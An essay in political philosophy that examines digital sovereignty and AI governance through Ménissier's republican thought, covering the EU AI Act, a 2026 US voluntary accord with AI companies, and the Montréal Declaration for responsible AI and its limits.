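The EU has kept the power to make law. The European Parliament voted for the AI Act on 13 March 2024. Boullier and Jean (2024) call the Act a fundamental step towards making the owners of AI systems responsible for them, though they think it also needs practical methods. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. It covers companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, and allows for fines. This counts against Ménissier's claim that a border-based concept of sovereignty cannot guide regulation, because the EU uses access to its market as a border.

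Europe regulates technology that it could not easily replace. SKEMA Publika (2026), a French think tank, argues that sovereignty now depends on mastering complex systems as well as producing them, and that Europe does not control most of the components of these systems. Ménissier's lecture slides of June 2026 likewise list a loss of sovereignty and the threat of interference among the current risks to education.

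In the United States, by contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, but it faces no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

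Bodin's sovereign makes law without conditions, whereas here a president agrees on rules with the companies that will have to follow them, and the companies hire their own auditors. This partly resembles Ménissier's bargaining scenario, except that the companies negotiate for themselves and do not claim to speak for their users, so only the government represents the people who use AI.

The government may still have power over the companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. As in the republican example of the kind master, a power can matter even when its holder does not use it, and companies that expect a law may behave as if it already existed. But the threat of regulation works only while companies find it credible, and citizens cannot go to court over a broken promise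 as they could over a broken law.

In other cases the government and the companies share power. Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have agreed to let the US Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models before public release. Officials depend on this access to learn what the models can do.

The US government also uses the companies to increase its influence abroad. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation promoted exports of American AI as a way for allies to gain "sovereign" technology, and it rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Countries that accept the offer may gain control over how they use AI, but they would still depend on American suppliers and perhaps on Washington. They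 may not be fully able to choose between a powerful company and a powerful state, since the same contract can make them dependent on both.

### Law, territory and force

Defenders of the classical view can reply that states still have everything that made them sovereign. The Conseil d'État (2024), France's highest administrative court, lists the traditional attributes of sovereignty as a monopoly on legitimate violence and the power to raise taxes, control borders, issue money and impose legal norms on a territory. AI developers have none of these. Their data centres stand on a state's land and use its electricity, and their executives can go to prison. The sociologist Dominique Boullier is right to ask, in a 2022 paper on the power of platforms, whether these companies control anything like a territory.

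States have also become more assertive since Ménissier wrote. Nocetti (2023), in *La souveraineté numérique, un instrument de politique étrangère*, argues that the war in Ukraine sped up a worldwide move towards digital sovereignty, which the pandemic had already strengthened.

Ménissier can accept much of this reply. He never says that platforms have become states, and he opens his text by noting that state bodies and patriotic companies are among those promoting innovation and that some states commission cyberattacks. The reply is a stronger objection to his claim that the classical idea "can no longer" apply to the digital world. The AI Act and the end of Libra suggest that a state or union of states with a large market and the will to act can still impose its law on a platform.

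A state's control over force and territory is most useful against companies based within its borders. The US government can search an American developer's offices or stop it from releasing a model. A European government can fine the developer or exclude it from the market, but exclusion would also cut off the schools, hospitals and ministries that rely on its services. The more a country's institutions depend on a foreign supplier, the more the country harms itself by using the legal power it still has over that supplier.

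## How citizens could regain control: deliberation, skills and civic virtue

States that depend on foreign AI suppliers harm themselves when they use the law against those suppliers, so Ménissier also looks to citizens as a source of power. In texts from 2019 to 2021, he considers public deliberation about AI, teaching digital skills as civic skills, and local control of data. All three remedies require civic virtue, which is citizens' energy and willingness to act for the common good.

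### The "Machiavellian moment"

In *The Machiavellian Moment* (1975), the historian J. G. A. Pocock used the title phrase for both the period when Machiavelli's ideas took shape in Florence and a problem that other republics later faced. A republic claims to stand for lasting values, but it exists in one place and time, and events beyond its control can destroy it. The moment comes when citizens realise that their republic is mortal and try to keep it stable anyway. They have only their institutions and their own virtue to protect it against fortune and corruption. Pocock followed this problem from Florence to seventeenth-century England and the American founding.

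Ménissier borrowed the phrase for *Un « moment machiavélien » pour l'intelligence artificielle ?*, a 2020 article in the journal *Raisons politiques*. Its subtitle names the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles from 2018. The title is a question and does not reveal his answer. In the lecture *Quelle éthique pour l'IA ?*, Ménissier (2019) mentioned the Declaration only in passing, as a sign that citizens wanted an ethics of AI. He noted that campaign groups, political institutions and companies such as Google and Microsoft were asking for one too.

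By Pocock's definition alone, the Declaration would count as a Machiavellian moment if citizens saw that AI could undo their institutions and acted together to preserve them. Whether they did depends on who deliberated in Montréal and what they had the power to decide.

### Deliberation in Montréal

The Université de Montréal began the project in November 2017 with a draft built on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. According to Université de Montréal (2018), it held dozens of events over the next year, including citizens' cafés and "co-construction" days. Participants discussed scenarios about topics such as smart cities and work. They first identified ethical problems that might exist in 2025, then proposed ways to regulate AI between 2018 and 2020. Autumn sessions covered democracy and the environment. People could also answer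 an online questionnaire or send in written briefs.

The process changed the text. By the Montréal Declaration's own account, the final version has ten principles. Justice and knowledge are no longer headings, and solidarity, equity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability are new. The fifth principle, democratic participation, is the closest to republican freedom. It requires AI systems to be intelligible, justifiable and open to democratic scrutiny, debate and control. Université de Montréal's *La Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018) also addresses people who want to contest bad or careless uses of AI or to alert the public. *Les chantiers prioritaires et leurs recommandations pour le développement responsable de l'IA* (2018), which Voarino, Gagné and Vézy helped to draft, includes participatory governance and digital literacy among the project's priorities for later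 work.

A follower of Machiavelli might worry about how smoothly the Montreal Declaration came together. *The Montreal Declaration*, an account from inside the project published in The Conversation, describes a text that came out of "vast consensus" and that its supporters signed in front of about 500 people. Ménissier counts the absence of conflict among the signs of a corrupt republic. People can easily agree on principles such as well-being or caution when nobody has to give anything up.

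Raso (2024), a legal scholar who uses the Declaration as her main example, describes "responsible AI" as a movement that resembles public law but largely regulates itself. She thinks it separates the future effects of AI too sharply from its past and present ones, and she wants regulation that makes room for conflict. The Montréal scenarios illustrate her point because participants discussed an imaginary 2025, so they had no grievance or opponent, unlike someone whom an existing system has refused a loan. The participants could also only advise those in power, since their proposals were not binding.

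### Digital skills as civic skills

Some citizens could not take part in such a process. In the second half of his text on digital sovereignty, Ménissier cites 2019 figures from INSEE, the French statistics office. That year, 15% of people aged 15 or over had not used the internet in the previous twelve months, and 38% of users lacked at least one basic digital skill. INSEE classed 17% of the population as digitally illiterate, and later put the figure at 15% for 2021. Older people, people with low incomes or few qualifications, and residents of the overseas departments were the most affected. Among those with no internet at home, 41% said they lacked the skills and 32% cited the cost of equipment.

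At the time, the French government planned to put every administrative procedure online by 2022. Ménissier feared that this would make vulnerable people more vulnerable. One can share his concern on republican grounds, because someone who needs a nephew or a charity worker to claim a benefit depends on the helper's goodwill, however kind the helper is.

Ménissier praises the public programmes and charities that teach people to use computers, but he wants them to be more ambitious. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, divided digital skills into four areas: finding information, communicating, solving problems such as banking online, and using software. Ménissier argues that these are civic skills as well as "pragmatic" aids to finding work and joining in social life. He compares them to literacy, which spread ideas of emancipation and helped people think critically.

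The comparison with literacy holds only in part. Anyone who could read a pamphlet could judge its argument, but someone who can send email and pay bills online may have no idea why a feed shows one story and hides another. None of Eurostat's four areas covers finding out how an agency's software reached a decision or how to appeal against it. Civic training would have to teach these things, but Ménissier does not set out a curriculum.

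### From users to a public

Ménissier hopes that users with civic skills could become a "public" in the American philosopher John Dewey's sense. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey argued that a public forms when people notice that they are affected by dealings they had no part in, and organise to control the effects. People who live downstream from a factory, for instance, have no contract with its owner, but they become a public when they trace their illnesses to the same polluted water and demand a remedy. The idea suits digital users because a public needs a shared problem but not the long common history that Ménissier finds missing from online communities. But Dewey feared that modern publics often fail to form because the causes of their troubles are too remote to see, and opaque algorithms make those causes even harder to see.

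Ménissier's programme also includes practice in making technology. France already had public centres where people could go online and get help, and he agrees with those who want to turn them into workshops where people make and modify technology themselves. He presents these workshops, together with an internet richer in demanding content, as a way out of digital consumerism. He writes that institutions cannot recreate by themselves the popular power that makes them legitimate, so they have to release the people's energy. The workshops also fit his worry that constant digital assistance weakens virtù, because people who build or repair a tool learn something of what it can do and get some practice in acting on the world.

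The workshops would also use local open data, which public bodies publish for anyone to reuse. Ménissier gives no example, but a town might publish, for each district, the number of households that its software selects for benefit checks. Residents at a workshop could map the figures, find that most checks fall on one district and take the map to the council, which would have to defend the pattern or change it. The residents would have learned a skill, discovered a common problem and contested a power over them. Ménissier hopes that a community rooted in its territory can take back its own resources and reinvent a form of general interest, which he calls a way to invent "the new Athens".

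His 2019 lecture gives a more concrete example of local power. Households with solar panels or wind turbines may produce more electricity than they use, and could supply a neighbourhood. Ménissier asks what rules would ensure that this energy is shared fairly. These households would own something others need, which is rarely true of their data.

Finally, Ménissier wants civic communities on a European scale. He thinks protecting national industries is too narrow a response to companies of this size, and he recalls the damage nationalism did in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He suggests that good cultural content online could give Europeans a taste for complexity and eventually draw them into new civic communities. This is the least convincing step in his programme, because people who enjoy the same documentaries have made no more commitment to one another than Facebook's users have.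 He says constituent power requires citizens to commit themselves to defending shared values, but he does not explain how an audience would come to do so.

### Which kind of virtue?

In the 2019 lecture, Ménissier distinguishes four families of ethics. Consequentialists judge an act by its effects, while deontologists start from duty. Virtue ethics concerns the character traits, such as courage or justice, that good conduct expresses and strengthens. The fourth family, which he calls axiological, puts one value, such as God's will or nature, above all others. He wants people to use all four to evaluate AI, and he complains that consequentialism dominates.

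He objects that nobody can foresee the effects of an innovation well, because users often turn it to purposes its designers never imagined. He also objects to the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that collected 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in a fatal accident. Every answer leaves someone dead, which discourages people from looking for a way to avoid the deaths.

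Ménissier's programme needs honesty and moderation as well as Machiavelli's virtù, because honest and moderate users may never attend a council meeting, and energetic ones may attend to serve a faction.

Ménissier has since spoken on virtue and technologies of influence (2023) and on the algorithmic capture of democracy (2024). The word "capture" recalls his older definition of corruption as the capture of the state by a particular will, but the word alone does not show that the 2024 talk makes the same argument. *IA et démocratie*, the programme of a Sorbonne seminar organised by Gefen and Tallent, lists another talk for 18 June 2026, "What does AI lack to be political?", but gives no summary of it.

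The organisers themselves write that large language models extract general statistical truths from a chaos of data, whereas democracy turns people's scattered preferences into legitimate decisions. They ask whether conflicts of values are merely problems of optimisation, and they favour tools that assist collective deliberation over tools that replace it. Ménissier's account of the general interest gives a reason to agree. A model that calculated an acceptable compromise would give citizens a result without the experience of reaching it, and he considers that experience part of what makes them citizens.

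### Local skills and global companies

The residents who mapped the benefit checks could make their council change its policy, but they couldn't make it change software that a company owns and rents to hundreds of towns. A town can cancel its contract with a supplier it dislikes, though every alternative may run on a model from one of the same few developers. Open data could even strengthen these developers, since they have the most computing power to exploit it.

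Collective ownership would go further than workshops. Alombert (2025), in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, asks whether people could produce AI together to escape the control of private companies that run it opaquely. They would need data centres and specialist staff as well as civic skills. Public funding does not guarantee public control either. Bretel's (2023) study of the Declaration's signatories, *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, records the complaint that Québec subsidises research while private interests take much of the benefit.

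Ménissier's best reply is that workshops would supply the popular power that institutions need, because citizens trained there could demand laws for a state or the EU to enforce. He never asks the workshops themselves to defeat the platforms. Literacy similarly helped nineteenth-century workers to organise unions and parties that won labour laws, although it gave them no control over factories.

This reply needs an institution to connect a workshop in one town to a parliament, and Ménissier proposes none in the sovereignty text. In his earlier book *La Liberté des contemporains*, however, he proposes a regular exchange between citizens' juries and representatives that could serve this purpose. A jury on AI could hear evidence from many local groups and require legislators to respond. He has not combined the two proposals in this way, but they fit together. Without some such link, his programme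 would probably produce well-informed citizens with little influence over the companies.

### Principles without penalties

The Declaration carries no sanctions. Martin (2021), in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, objects that talk of AI ethics gives the technology a veneer of social acceptability. If he is right, a declaration could do harm, because a company that signs it gains a good reputation without risking a penalty, and the public may feel less need for a law.

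Bretel, whose three supervisors included Ménissier, provides some evidence on what signing the Declaration changes. Between September and December 2023 he contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and interviewed about ten of them. The signatories ranged from investment funds and software companies to artists and human rights institutes. Some had signed after painful experiences such as harassment or identity theft. Many had little to do with computing and had signed because they took the text for a general charter of ethics. Signatories often used "responsibility" as a synonym for "ethics". Bretel concludes that AI organisations care about responsibility but are still working out the ethical and legal problems they face. He reports no case in which a signatory dropped or redesigned a product because of the Declaration. This is discouraging, since the organisations that agreed to talk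 were probably among the more committed.

The interviews also suggest why companies may like ethics. One respondent said that law is strong but slow, and that ethics can be applied sooner, though it is less coercive. A lawyer known to the same respondent's organisation was angry with ethicists for taking over work that belonged to lawyers. On this account, new technologies spend longer and longer under ethical guidance alone because it is cheaper and more flexible for the organisations concerned.

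Principles may still influence people who identify with them. In a thesis based on twelve interviews, Senneville Robert compared the consultation in Montréal with the one on Quayside, a smart district planned for Toronto, and found that members of Montréal's AI community identified more strongly with "ethical and responsible" development. One organisation in Bretel's study goes beyond good intentions by inspecting how its members comply with rules on matters such as personal information. These inspections can lead to requests for investigations into professional misconduct, but they rest on rules and powers that the Declaration did not create.

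In 2019 Ménissier described ethics as a separate source of norms, rather than a weaker kind of law. It can agree with law, custom or a profession's code, or oppose them, so people can use an ethical principle to criticise a practice that is still legal. In the introduction he co-signed in 2023, Berns and colleagues add that a serious ethics of AI has to deal with power, conflicts of values and the interests of those who deploy the technology, and they call this approach more political than ethical. Ménissier can therefore concede that a declaration restrains nobody by itself. Its value would be that it gives citizens a public promise to cite against a signatory, though they would still need a regulator, a court or an organised public to hold that signatory to account.
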